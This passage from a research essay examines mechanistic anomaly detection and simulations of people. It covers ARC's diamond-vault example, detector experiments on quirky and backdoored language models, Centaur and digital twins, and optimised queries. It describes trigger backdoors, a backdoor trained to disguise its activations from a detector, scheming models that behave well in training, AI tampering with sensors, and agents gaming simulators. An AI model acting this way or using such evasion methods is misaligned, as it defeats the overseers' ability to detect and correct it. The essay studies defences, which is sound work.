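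The owners start with trusted cases, in which the diamond appeared to stay in the vault and really did. In the predictions for these cases, millions of pixels form a diamond, the cameras show it from consistent angles, and it does not change over time. Something in the model's computation must produce this very specific pattern. The explanation, called π, might be that the model represents light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the model predicts an intact diamond on a new input, the owners test whether π still accounts for the prediction.

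If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, π fails. The atoms have changed, and the images match only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica would not satisfy π. The diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, whereas the theft is a huge disturbance engineered to leave no trace. Christiano suspects that no thief could steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason.

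Let f(x) be a number describing the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted data. On a new input x\*, the detector estimates how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the normal reasons. Suppose f is the probability that the biologist's copy gives to "repeat the experiment", which averages 0.60 over the archive and is 0.95 for a new query. If a small sample and a missing control, which normally lead to this answer, account for 0.33 of the 0.35 difference, the answer is normal. If they account for only 0.05, something else produced most of the difference.

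### The same test for an imitator

The detector relies on an explanation of why an imitator's answers match what the demonstrator would say. The trusted data are archive questions on which engineers have confirmed the match. The explanation might be that the copy identifies the sample size, the controls and the instruments in each question, and weighs them as the biologist does. But another copy might write a subquestion containing a phrase that usually came before an enthusiastic "yes" in the model's original training text. If the copy answering it says yes because of that phrase, the explanation no longer holds and the detector should flag the answer.

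The imitator's case is harder than the vault's in one respect, because engineers can't tell whether a new answer matches the biologist's without asking her, while the vault's owners can see that the new prediction shows a diamond. The engineers can only check whether the imitator produced the answer in the usual way and, if it did, infer that the answer probably still matches.

That inference fails if the copy's usual way of producing answers was wrong from the start. In the earlier example of the laboratory with the outdated method, a copy that had learned to distrust the laboratory itself would judge the laboratory's first modern result in the usual way. Its answer would be unfaithful, but the detector would not flag it. MAD is better suited to detecting a copy that starts doing something it never did on the archive, such as the program that matches the biologist until some event E.

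Christiano also suggested testing detectors on cases where a language model can produce the same output in two ways. For example, a character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because the model represents the character as lacking it. A mistake by the biologist's copy would be faithful to the biologist only if it had the second kind of cause. A detector that could distinguish the two causes would therefore be useful on familiar queries too.

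### What counts as an explanation

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three steps: defining "explanation" formally, finding explanations for a model's important behaviours, and checking whether a particular output is due to a given explanation. ARC saw the second step as the main technical risk.

ARC hopes to use heuristic explanations, since nobody expects to prove why a large network behaves as it does. These explanations rest on estimates that treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. Suppose each of two cameras shows the diamond 90% of the time. If they were independent, both would show it at the same time 81% of the time. If both actually show it 90% of the time, a single diamond in front of both cameras would explain the extra nine percentage points. An explanation of a network would contain a huge number of such connections.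 People would not have to understand them, because the detector only needs to check whether they account for a new output. This could make MAD easier than interpretability research, which tries to make a model's workings understandable to people.

Most behaviours have several causes, and engineers may not know which ones are bad. Christiano's rule requires only that the bad causes together produce no more than a small share, ε, of the behaviour on trusted data. The detector flags a new output if any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on trusted data leaves too much of that output unexplained.

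For example, suppose the copy's advice to repeat an experiment comes from small samples in 60% of archive cases, missing controls in 30%, faulty instruments in 9.5%, and unidentified causes in 0.5%. If ε is 1%, a set can leave out the unidentified causes but none of the others. The detector therefore passes advice due to a missing control, because every permitted set includes that cause, but flags advice due to an unidentified cause. If ε were 10%, a set could also leave out faulty instruments, so the detector would flag familiar, harmless advice. Engineers therefore need trusted data clean enough to justify a small ε.

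### Why unusual activations are not enough

Mahalanobis distance also uses a model's activations and may take much less effort, but Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, gives two reasons why looking for outliers among the activations is not an adequate substitute.

One problem is that such a detector treats every direction in the activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. In the biologist's copy, one direction might record the language of the query, and another might determine whether the copy recommends a toxicity test. A question in Swahili could shift the activations a long way along the first direction without changing the answer, while a modest shift along the second could be disastrous.

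The other reason is that the anomaly may lie in a combination of activations. Neyman gives the product of three activations as an example of a feature that could matter. Suppose each of three activations is either +1 or −1, and their product is always +1 on trusted queries. The possible combinations are then (+1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1). If these are equally common, each activation has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated. A new query produces (−1, −1, −1), whose product is −1. Its Mahalanobis distance is √3, the same as that of every trusted query, so the detector misses it, but a detector that used the product would catch it.

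Neyman instead proposes finding the features that explain why the model does well on trusted data, then using only those features to predict how well it does on the new input. If the model does well on that input but the features do not predict this, the success has some other cause and the detector flags the input.

### A slow model that engineers trust

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes a variant of MAD called safe distillation, for cases where engineers can formally specify what they want to learn from the model. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, explains it with two models. T is trusted but slow because it reasons at great length. U learns to do the same tasks much faster, but it may be a schemer that gives good answers only during training. An anomaly is defined precisely as an input on which U's answer differs from T's. The goal is a detector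 that flags every such input without running T and takes no longer than U.

The biologist and her copy fit this description closely. She is slow and trusted, the copy is fast, and running T corresponds to deferral. A solution that worked for them would provide the detector of unfaithful answers that the copy needs.

But T is a program, so engineers can inspect its code and run it as often as they like, which they can't do with a person. ARC has some hope of a fast detector because U can solve the same problems as T, so U should contain the information needed to predict T's answer. The biologist's copy, by contrast, may contain no information about what she would say on a new subject, in which case a detector could only show that something is missing.

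Amplified systems fit better. In the scheme described earlier, X learns to reproduce the answers that H′ and X reach together. Both the pair and the newly trained X are programs, so the pair could serve as T and the new X as U. A solution would detect when X's answer differed from the pair's, but not when the pair's answer differed from the biologist's.

Matolcsi doubts that having T helps much. As he recalls, ARC had only a vague idea of how to use it, by looking for parts of U that play the same role as parts of T. He compares a strong chess network with the minimax algorithm, which searches all possible continuations of a game and takes exponential time. The network and the algorithm often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps of the search. He sees the same problem when U answers in one step and T reasons at length, uses software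 tools or consults people. For example, the biologist may reread a paper or call a colleague before she answers, and her copy may contain nothing that corresponds to the call.

### When harmless novelty looks like tampering

Christiano recognised from the start that MAD might flag good outcomes if they came about in an unusual way. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, so it stays in place because nothing disturbs it. If a thief then appears and an AI guarding the vault stops the theft with a clever new defence, the diamond is safe for an unusual reason, and the detector may flag this just as it would flag tampering.

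Matolcsi thinks this problem is serious. He imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots, which the AI defeats with its own swarm, and doubts that any definition would count this as normal and tampering as abnormal. He also expects false alarms in much less exotic cases, such as a thief with a slightly different drill, while his former colleagues expected them only in stranger situations. No one could test who was right because ARC had no working algorithm and no clear idea of what one would look like, which worried him more than any single objection.

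A copy of the biologist would raise the same difficulty if it correctly answered a question about a new molecule by combining chemical principles it had never needed to combine before. Such false alarms are tolerable if they are rare, because the copy can defer those questions to a human. Christiano accepts flagging everything unfamiliar for human review in some applications, but doing so would restrict the copy to routine work.

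His proposed solution uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, both sensors give normal readings because it is there, whether nobody came or a new defence worked. If a thief tampers with both sensors, the two readings no longer share that cause. A detector could accept an unfamiliar chain of events as long as both readings were normal because the diamond was safe. For the biologist, engineers might use two records that both depend on what she believes, such as her written advice and her own choice of experiments.

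Matolcsi reports a later idea from ARC, which is to detect tampering by the contradictions it produces when it is incomplete. If half the steps of a cover-up are missing, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. Leaving out half the steps of an honest defence may let the thief take the diamond, but every camera will still show that it is gone. A detector could therefore use the model to predict what would happen if the AI took only some of its planned actions, and check the predictions for contradictions.

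He likes the idea but sees several gaps. An AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, and leaving out part of that plan might not produce a contradiction. If the thief tampers with them instead, removing half of an honest AI's defences would leave some cameras fooled and others not, so the honest AI would look guilty. ARC had no solution to this second problem.

Deliberate deception poses a different problem, because a scheming model may behave well in training to gain power later, then turn on its users for the same reason. A detector with a broad definition of "the usual reason" would detect no change, and one with a narrow definition would raise more false alarms.

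### What became of ARC's plan

ARC recommended Matolcsi's posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its work. In the comments on the first post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), an ARC researcher said that false positives in MAD were among the objections that worried them most. The researcher also said that MAD was partly a test case for a more limited goal, a theory of heuristic explanations that works on real networks.

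ARC has since given MAD a lower priority. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, describes it as an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". Many colleagues remained optimistic, but nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher could not explain how it would work.

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director. His post *Returning to ARC* describes a plan to explain how a network behaves in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use the predictions to train it better. The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. It also assumes that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a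 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He still expects explanations to help define training goals by the causes of a regularity, which is the idea behind the diamond example. ARC has done little on this recently because finding any explanation at all is probably the bottleneck.

ARC has also become stricter about what an explanation may take for granted. It used to accept some facts about a model's computations without explanation, for example that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. The risk was that "the model tells the truth" might be accepted in the same way. In a 2026 reply in the *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discussion, ARC wrote that it now tries to explain everything purely computational. It takes only facts about the outside world from data, and prefers simple ones. An explanation of the biologist's copy could then start from simple facts about her, such as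 her distrust of small samples, but not from "the copy agrees with her", because that is about as complicated as the copy itself.

### Detecting a change of character

Other researchers have tried simpler detectors on existing language models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer questions as two kinds of character. A model answers as accurately as it can when the prompt contains an Alice-like name, and follows a faulty rule when it contains a Bob-like name. The detector is trained only on Alice's answers and must flag when the model is answering as Bob. The biologist's institute would face a similar task if her copy sometimes answered like someone else.

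EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiments, had run an easier version in 2023. Its detector ranked a random Bob example as stranger than a random Alice example 95% of the time on average. This percentage is called the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%. But the name "Alice" appeared in every trusted prompt, so a detector could succeed just by detecting its absence.

To prevent this, Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test examples used 12 other names of each kind and the hardest quarter of the questions, so the detector also had to handle harmless differences from the trusted examples. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, science and several other subjects.

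Some detectors used the models' activations directly. Others used attribution, which estimates how much replacing part of a model's activations, for example with their average, would change the final answer. "Probe shift" estimates how far such replacements would mislead a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from its internal layers. A sparse autoencoder separates activations into many features, few of which are active at once.

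They also compared online and offline detectors. An online detector evaluates each query as it arrives, using only trusted data as a reference. An offline detector can first analyse all the test queries together, without labels showing which are anomalous. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the detectors. The local outlier factor measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours, and quantum entropy finds directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data.

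| Setting | Information | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 82% | 74% |
| Online | Activations | Local outlier factor | 85% | 76% |
| Online | Attribution | Local outlier factor | 85% | 73% |
| Online | Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 85% | 74% |
| Online | Sparse autoencoder | Number of features never active on trusted data | not reported | 74% |
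| Online | Answers to a reworded question | Size of the change | 51% | not reported |
| Offline | Activations | Quantum entropy | 94% | 79% |

Offline detection did better, probably because Bob makes the same kind of mistake every time and a detector can learn the pattern from many examples. An institute could use offline detection to review a month of queries, but it would need an online detector to stop the first disastrous answer.

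A detector with an AUROC of 85% may also be less useful than it sounds. If the scores for Alice and Bob followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 20% of Bob's answers at a false positive rate of 1%.

No detector worked well on every task. The detectors' average AUROC on the five arithmetic tasks was between 86% and 97% for both models. On judging whether a text is positive or negative, it was 49% for Mistral and 53% for Llama. On city populations, it was 91% for Mistral but 49% for Llama. Some of the models had barely learned to treat the characters differently, which explains part of Llama's poor average. But Llama had learned the difference on the sentiment and population tasks, and the detectors' average was still close to guessing on both.

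Scoring the same activations differently added little. Across tasks and layers, results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for the sparse autoencoder. Attribution results were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining attribution with activations did not improve detection.

The detectors worked even when Bob gave the same answer as Alice. With Mistral, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance was 83% on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 79% where they disagree. This is encouraging for MAD, because the detector must have detected something about how the model worked, or at least about which character it was imitating. A similar detector for the biologist's copy might flag a change of character before it caused a mistake, but it would also defer many correct answers.

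### Comparing a new answer with trusted ones

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses changes in loss instead of activations. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss changes on each input. The loss measures how improbable the model's original answer becomes, so nobody needs to know the right answer. If the model uses the same internal mechanisms for two inputs, their losses should rise and fall together.

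Suppose four changes to the weights alter the loss on a trusted query by +2, −1, −2 and +1. The same changes alter the loss on one new query by +4, −2, −4 and +2, so its correlation with the trusted query is 1. They alter the loss on another new query by +1, +2, −1 and −2, so its correlation is 0. In its basic form, the detector averages a new query's correlations with all the trusted queries and flags the query if the average is low. The method adapts influence functions, which researchers normally use to measure how individual training examples affect a model's behaviour.

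Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain why this should expose a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Changing the weights in some directions quickly damages ordinary performance, while changing them in others barely affects it. A hidden behaviour has to rely mostly on the directions that barely affect ordinary performance, or it would disrupt ordinary answers and be noticed. Its loss therefore responds to different weight changes than the loss on ordinary answers does. They confirmed this in a network with about 12,500 weights, although the network only narrowly met the theoretical condition for detection (1.15, where detection requires more than 1). An honest mistake by the biologist's copy isn't necessarily separate from its ordinary behaviour in this way.

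Christiano had suggested backdoors as a test of MAD because they give one model two clearly different mechanisms. On image models with seven kinds of backdoor, the best online version of functional attribution had an average defence rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. A method that did nothing would score 0.5, and one that cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 10% while lowering the model's accuracy by four percentage points would score 0.93. The ratings use each detector's best threshold, which engineers would not know in advance. When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training data, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

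The results for language models were stronger. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained models to reply with a fixed hateful phrase when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt, and the complex one was a biography describing the user as a software engineer. In the "disguised" case, they also trained the model to make its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector when the tag was present. The table gives the AUROC after the longest training in each case.

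| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | Gemma 2 2B | 94% | 97% | 100% |
| Simple trigger | Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Complex trigger | Gemma 2 2B | 55% | 76% | 98% |
| Disguised | Gemma 2 2B | 66% | 91% | 100% |

The disguise was designed to evade a different detector, so the last row does not show how well functional attribution would resist a disguise designed to evade it. The hateful phrase also makes the test easier because it is nothing like the model's ordinary replies. The method measures the loss on the reply, so some of its success may come from the unusual words.

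A further test avoids that problem by using quirky arithmetic models that can only answer "True" or "False". The character Alice adds correctly, while the character Bob raises the first digit of every sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. An offline version of functional attribution separated the two characters perfectly. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so the experiment left out the harmless novelty that Johnston and colleagues had included. Arithmetic was also already the easiest subject for their detectors.

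On ordinary unfamiliar images, functional attribution was competitive but not the best. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its online version reached an AUROC of 86.5% on similar but unfamiliar images, while a method based on distance to the nearest familiar examples reached 90.6%.

Functional attribution is also slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per query for a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Checking every query in the billion-person tree described earlier would take that processor about 420 years. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector to select suspicious cases and functional attribution only to confirm them. The faster detector would still have to catch the bad queries, which the activation-based detectors often failed to do with the complex trigger.

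Functional attribution also depends on the quality of the trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same backdoor trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the basic version fell from 98% to 93%. Engineers have to trust both the model's answers to the trusted examples and how it produced them. With the biologist's archive, they can check only the answers. If her copy has been judging results by the laboratory's name all along, its answer about the modern method will probably correlate well with the trusted ones and pass.

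## Do existing simulations of people give warning before they fail?

The detectors described so far were mostly tested on image classifiers, safety monitors and models playing characters called Alice and Bob. Other researchers have built imitators of real people and compared their answers to new questions with people's answers. These imitators often beat older models, but their answers can differ greatly from people's on unfamiliar material. None of the studies below reports testing whether anything measurable when a query arrives, such as the imitator's confidence, predicts these differences.

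### Centaur on unfamiliar experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained an open language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, imitates participants in general rather than one particular person, but it takes a participant's earlier choices in an experiment as input when predicting the next one.

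They scored each model by the probability it gave to what people chose. The table converts their scores into a typical probability (the geometric mean). The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists designed for particular kinds of experiment.

| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar experiments | The participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A treasure hunt with magic carpets | The story (training had spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
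| A game of choosing between three sources of reward | The number of options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Questions from a law school admission test | The whole subject, logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur came first every time, and it also did well on six further experiments outside its training data. But some of the changes were mild. For example, the training data had no game with exactly three options, but it had similar games with two and with more than three. Comparing the rows doesn't show how much accuracy Centaur lost with each change, because people are more predictable in some experiments than in others. Centaur's 19% on logical reasoning beat Llama's result, but that doesn't show that Centaur imitates people faithfully on that task.

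Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, measured the effect of unfamiliarity more directly by training 14 smaller models on the same data. The eight most comparable models gave people's choices a typical probability of 58% to 60% on familiar experiments and 36% to 45% on 18 new ones, where larger models did better. All 14 beat an ordinary 14-billion-parameter language model on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones, partly because some of the other 11 were much smaller than that model.

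The biologist's institute could therefore test several copies on held-back archive questions, find them almost equally good, and still not know which would do best on a new subject.

### When the imitator has to continue from its own choices

Centaur's scores come from predicting each choice from the person's actual earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that a model can do this well and still behave quite unlike a person when it has only its own earlier choices to go on. Suppose someone picks the left option 53 times, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and picks the right one 47 times. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but run on its own choices it would pick the same option forever.

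Researchers ran Centaur on its own choices in three tasks. In the first, one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur adapted only weakly compared with a standard learning formula, and in some runs it never switched. This task did not compare Centaur with people. The second task was in Centaur's training data. People explore more in this task when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not show this pattern. The third was a card-sorting test outside its training data, in which the sorting rule changes without notice. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by keeping to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

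Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur alone on the second task, and reported that it earned about as much as people (an average of 54.1 points compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams measured different things, and similar totals can come from different patterns of choices. Simulated participants may still be useful for some purposes. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories built from Centaur's simulated choices can generalise to people, based on tests against ten held-out human experiments.

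A tree of copies of the biologist would also take its own output as input, so high accuracy on her archive would not show that the tree behaves like a team of biologists.

### Does Centaur read the instructions?

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) replaced the instructions of four experiments with an order to always answer "J". A person would presumably obey, so an imitator that took the order into account should have stopped matching the original participants' choices. Centaur matched them less well than before, but still better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. Given only the list of past choices, it still outperformed the cognitive models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat a choice.

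The test has a weakness. The text after the new order still showed a participant pressing other keys, so a good predictor might reasonably infer that the participant was ignoring the order. But Jeffery Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, also report that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experiment is changed in simple ways or the instructions are absurd.

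Oh and Gobet tested whether the record of past choices alone could explain their models' accuracy. Across 27 experiments, they replaced the details of what participants saw and of the feedback they received with generic placeholders. This removed 76% of what the models had learned and left them worse than chance, so the models depended on those details.

These results are compatible, because a model can use the details of a task and still overlook an instruction that changes what a person would do with them. In an otherwise familiar query, the biologist's copy might weigh sample sizes and controls exactly as she does but overlook an instruction to assume that the subjects were patients, not mice.

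### Digital twins of survey participants

A digital twin imitates one particular person, so it is closer to the biologist's copy. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made twins of people in the Twin-2K-500 dataset by giving the language model GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions and asking it to answer as that person. They ran 19 new studies in which 1,784 of the original participants and their twins answered the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article and attitudes to hiring by algorithm.

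Accuracy here is 1 minus the average difference between a person's answer and their twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than other people had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
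|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| No model, answers chosen at random | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers raised its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over giving it no personal information. The answers helped more with ranking people, but the correlation of 0.20 was still weak. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information (17.5% of the scale away) than to those of the people they imitated (25.2%). Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the Twin-2K-500 data. The best correlation they found was 0.23. Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1 as the basis for twins.

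Familiar tests made the twins look better than they were. People tend to keep whichever option is preselected for them, and the twins strongly reproduced this tendency in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training text included the classic result. The biologist's copy could similarly look faithful on textbook questions, which she answers like everyone else, even if it had learned little about her.

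Training a model on the same people's behaviour in several tasks may help it predict their choices across tasks. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people complete several of 12 tasks, then trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. They tested it on people who were not in the training data. When the two tasks were of different kinds, the model typically gave a probability of 46% to the choices people made in reward-learning games, compared with 41% for an ordinary language model given the same information. In social tasks, such as dividing money, the figures were much closer, at 31.3% and 30.7%. So behaviour in one kind of task carries some information about behaviour in another, but how much depends heavily on the task.

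### How much agreement is possible?

People don't always give the same answer when asked a question again, which limits how closely any imitator can match them. They misread questions, guess, forget what they said and change their minds. Toubia and colleagues repeated questions after about two weeks and gave each participant the same version of each experiment, so that differences in wording could not change the answers.

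Researchers usually correct for this inconsistency by dividing the twin's accuracy by the person's own retest accuracy. For the original Twin-2K-500 tests, this gives the relative accuracy reported earlier:

72 / 82 ≈ 88%.

This ratio looks impressive partly because random answers also score well on it. If people were equally consistent in the 19 newer studies, the twins' relative accuracy there would be 74.8/82, or 91%. The model with no personal information would get 90%, and random answers would get 77%. A more informative ratio also subtracts the random score:

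(74.8 − 62.9) / (82 − 62.9) ≈ 62%.

On this scale, random answers score 0%, the model with no personal information scores 55%, and a twin that agrees with its human as often as the human agrees with themselves scores 100%.

Inconsistency in people's answers does not explain the low correlations either. Suppose people's first and second answers correlate at 0.7. Even a perfect measure of each person's stable opinion would correlate with one set of answers at only √0.7, or 0.84. Dividing the twins' correlation of 0.20 by 0.84 to correct for this raises it only to 0.24.

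Retest accuracy is only a loose upper bound, and it doesn't distinguish carelessness from a real change of mind. If the biologist reads a convincing paper between two tests, her copy should give her second answer.

### Confidence sets for simulated surveys

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) presents a method for stating how wrong a simulated survey might be. The survey simulates a population rather than an individual, and the method is meant to give an interval that contains the population's true average answer, say, 95% of the time.

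The difficulty is that simulated answers are almost free. If 60% of simulated people say yes but only 40% of real people would, a million simulated answers give a very narrow interval around 60%, which is precise and wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore limit the number of simulated answers, k. For a yes-or-no question, the basic interval is

ȳ ± z × s × √(C/k),

where ȳ is the average simulated answer, s is the standard deviation of the answers, z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and C is a fixed number above 1 that widens the interval. They test different values of k on past questions that real people have answered. They start from the smallest and stop before the intervals miss the real average too often. The same k then applies to new questions.

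The selected k, divided by C, estimates how many real people the model is worth. On 385 questions about social opinions, GPT-4o was the best of eight models, worth about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models predicted how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer. An ordinary poll of 58 people on an evenly split question has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and a poll of 20 people has a margin of about 22.

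The method comes with a guarantee, which holds however bad the model is. With m past questions and a permitted miss rate of α, the interval contains the true average with a probability of at least about

1 − α − √(2/m).

This is 86% for α = 5% and the 231 past questions used in each opinion test. In practice, the intervals missed at about the permitted rate or less often.

But the guarantee is an average over questions, and it assumes that new questions come from the same source as past ones. Suppose the intervals are right for 99% of 950 ordinary questions but only 20% of 50 strange ones. Overall, they are right for the guaranteed 95% of questions, yet they miss 40 of the 50 strange ones. If half of all questions later become strange, the intervals will be right only about 60% of the time. Since k is the same for every question, the method does not widen the interval for unfamiliar questions.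 The institute could use it to judge how far to trust a copy on a whole category of questions, but not to decide which query to defer.

### What might have served as a warning

Binz and colleagues came closest to testing a model's confidence. They compared Centaur's uncertainty about each choice with how long people took to make it, using nearly 4 million response times. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty explained 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for one based on Llama's. Centaur's uncertainty is therefore related to people's hesitation, but a faithful copy should be unsure when the person is torn, so this does not show that uncertainty reveals the copy's mistakes. The response times also came from experiments in the training collection, where a warning is least necessary.

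Disagreement among models looks promising as a warning sign, since Oh and Gobet's models performed alike on familiar experiments and very differently on new ones. However, these are average scores, and the differences partly reflect model size. Oh and Gobet do not report whether the models disagreed more on the particular choices they got wrong, and models that share training data can also make the same errors.

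Peng and colleagues found patterns in where twins failed. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and higher on questions about cognitive skills and technology. Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A detector could use these patterns before the twin answers. But the researchers found them by comparing the twins' answers with people's afterwards, and do not report using them to predict failures in a further study. Experts who tried to predict the twins' behaviour generally failed.

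Their data are public, so other researchers could test several possible warnings. For each question, they could record the twin's confidence, its disagreement with twins built on other models, and the question's distance from the 500 earlier ones. They could also compare the twin's answer with the one the model gives without personal information, since a small difference might mean that the personal data was irrelevant to the question. They could then measure what share of the largest errors each warning catches at a fixed false positive rate. Some errors would remain unpredictable because the person, not the twin, made a mistake, so the test would work best with people who had answered the new questions twice.

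### From survey answers to research questions

These findings come from surveys and laboratory tasks, in which people usually choose from a few options or a short scale and need little time. The biologist's answers can run to several paragraphs and depend on hours of thought. None of these studies measured how consistent an expert is on such questions, or compared an expert's copy with the expert on a problem new to both.

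Her copy has an easier task in some ways, so the twins' correlation of 0.20 is a poor estimate of how it would perform. It learns from 20,000 answers about her work, while a twin has to predict someone's view of hiring algorithms from their personality tests and shopping choices. Her answers also follow partly from facts and logic that a strong model can work out.

But a model's own knowledge can also make it less faithful. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to show perfect knowledge where their humans did not. If the biologist would say she doesn't know, a copy that answers correctly has stopped imitating her, and her record of good judgement no longer gives the institute a reason to trust it.

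## What happens when queries are optimised?

In most of the tests described so far, nobody chose the queries for their effect on the imitator. An optimised query is one that a search selected for its high score on some measure, such as the imitator's own rating. The search may be an attack or an ordinary attempt to find a good plan. Searching for high scores also finds queries that score highly by mistake, so a detector that misses very few errors can still miss the one the search selects.

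### Searches with and without an attacker

Suppose the institute wants a plan for its next experiment. A program called a planner writes a million plans, the biologist's copy rates each one out of 100, and the institute carries out the plan with the highest rating. Because the planner selects queries by the answers they get, a mistaken high rating counts as much as a deserved one, so an overrated plan can win even though nobody is trying to fool the copy.

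Reinforcement learning runs a similar search over a longer period, because it makes whatever earned a high rating more common. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which presents a method for training AI agents, gives an example with a simulated customer. When the simulator's replies were very predictable, the agent's training reward rose faster and higher than when they were more varied, but its score on a separate test rose and then fell. With more varied replies, the test score did not decline. The paper's explanation is that an agent can learn the simulator's quirks, such as which phrasing draws out extra hints.

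Simulated people may also be too generous to begin with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users complained less when a conversation went wrong and often gave more favourable ratings. Doing well with a simulator therefore shows only that an agent can handle that simulator. Such weaknesses can stay hidden until a search finds them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that a flaw in one judge model was discovered only when ordinary training against it collapsed.

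An amplified system can optimise its queries without any ratings. If a copy of the biologist gets a vague answer to a subquestion, it may reword the subquestion until the answer sounds confident. This selects for wording that produces confident answers, whether or not they are justified. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano warns that a group of copies applies selection pressure to the patterns of behaviour that spread through it, and that some of these patterns could come to pursue goals of their own.

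An attacker wants the oracle to make a mistake. For example, a company could reword its sales pitch hundreds of times until the oracle recommends its microscope. If the planner and the company both search for the highest rating, they can find the same mistakes. The institute can limit its own search, but the company decides how long to keep trying, can study the detector and can reuse any wording that works.

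### Why the best-rated plan can be an error

Suppose the copy badly overrates 100 of the million plans, and all 100 outscore every sound plan. A detector catches 95 of them, and the planner discards those. The other five make up only about 0.0005% of the plans left, but they still outscore every sound plan, so the top-rated plan, the only one the institute will use, is one of the five.

The detector would have to catch all 100 to change the outcome. If it misses each one independently with a probability of 5%, it has about a 0.6% chance of doing so. In general, if a detector has a miss rate of m and faces N independent attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is

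1 − (1 − m)^N.

| Miss rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
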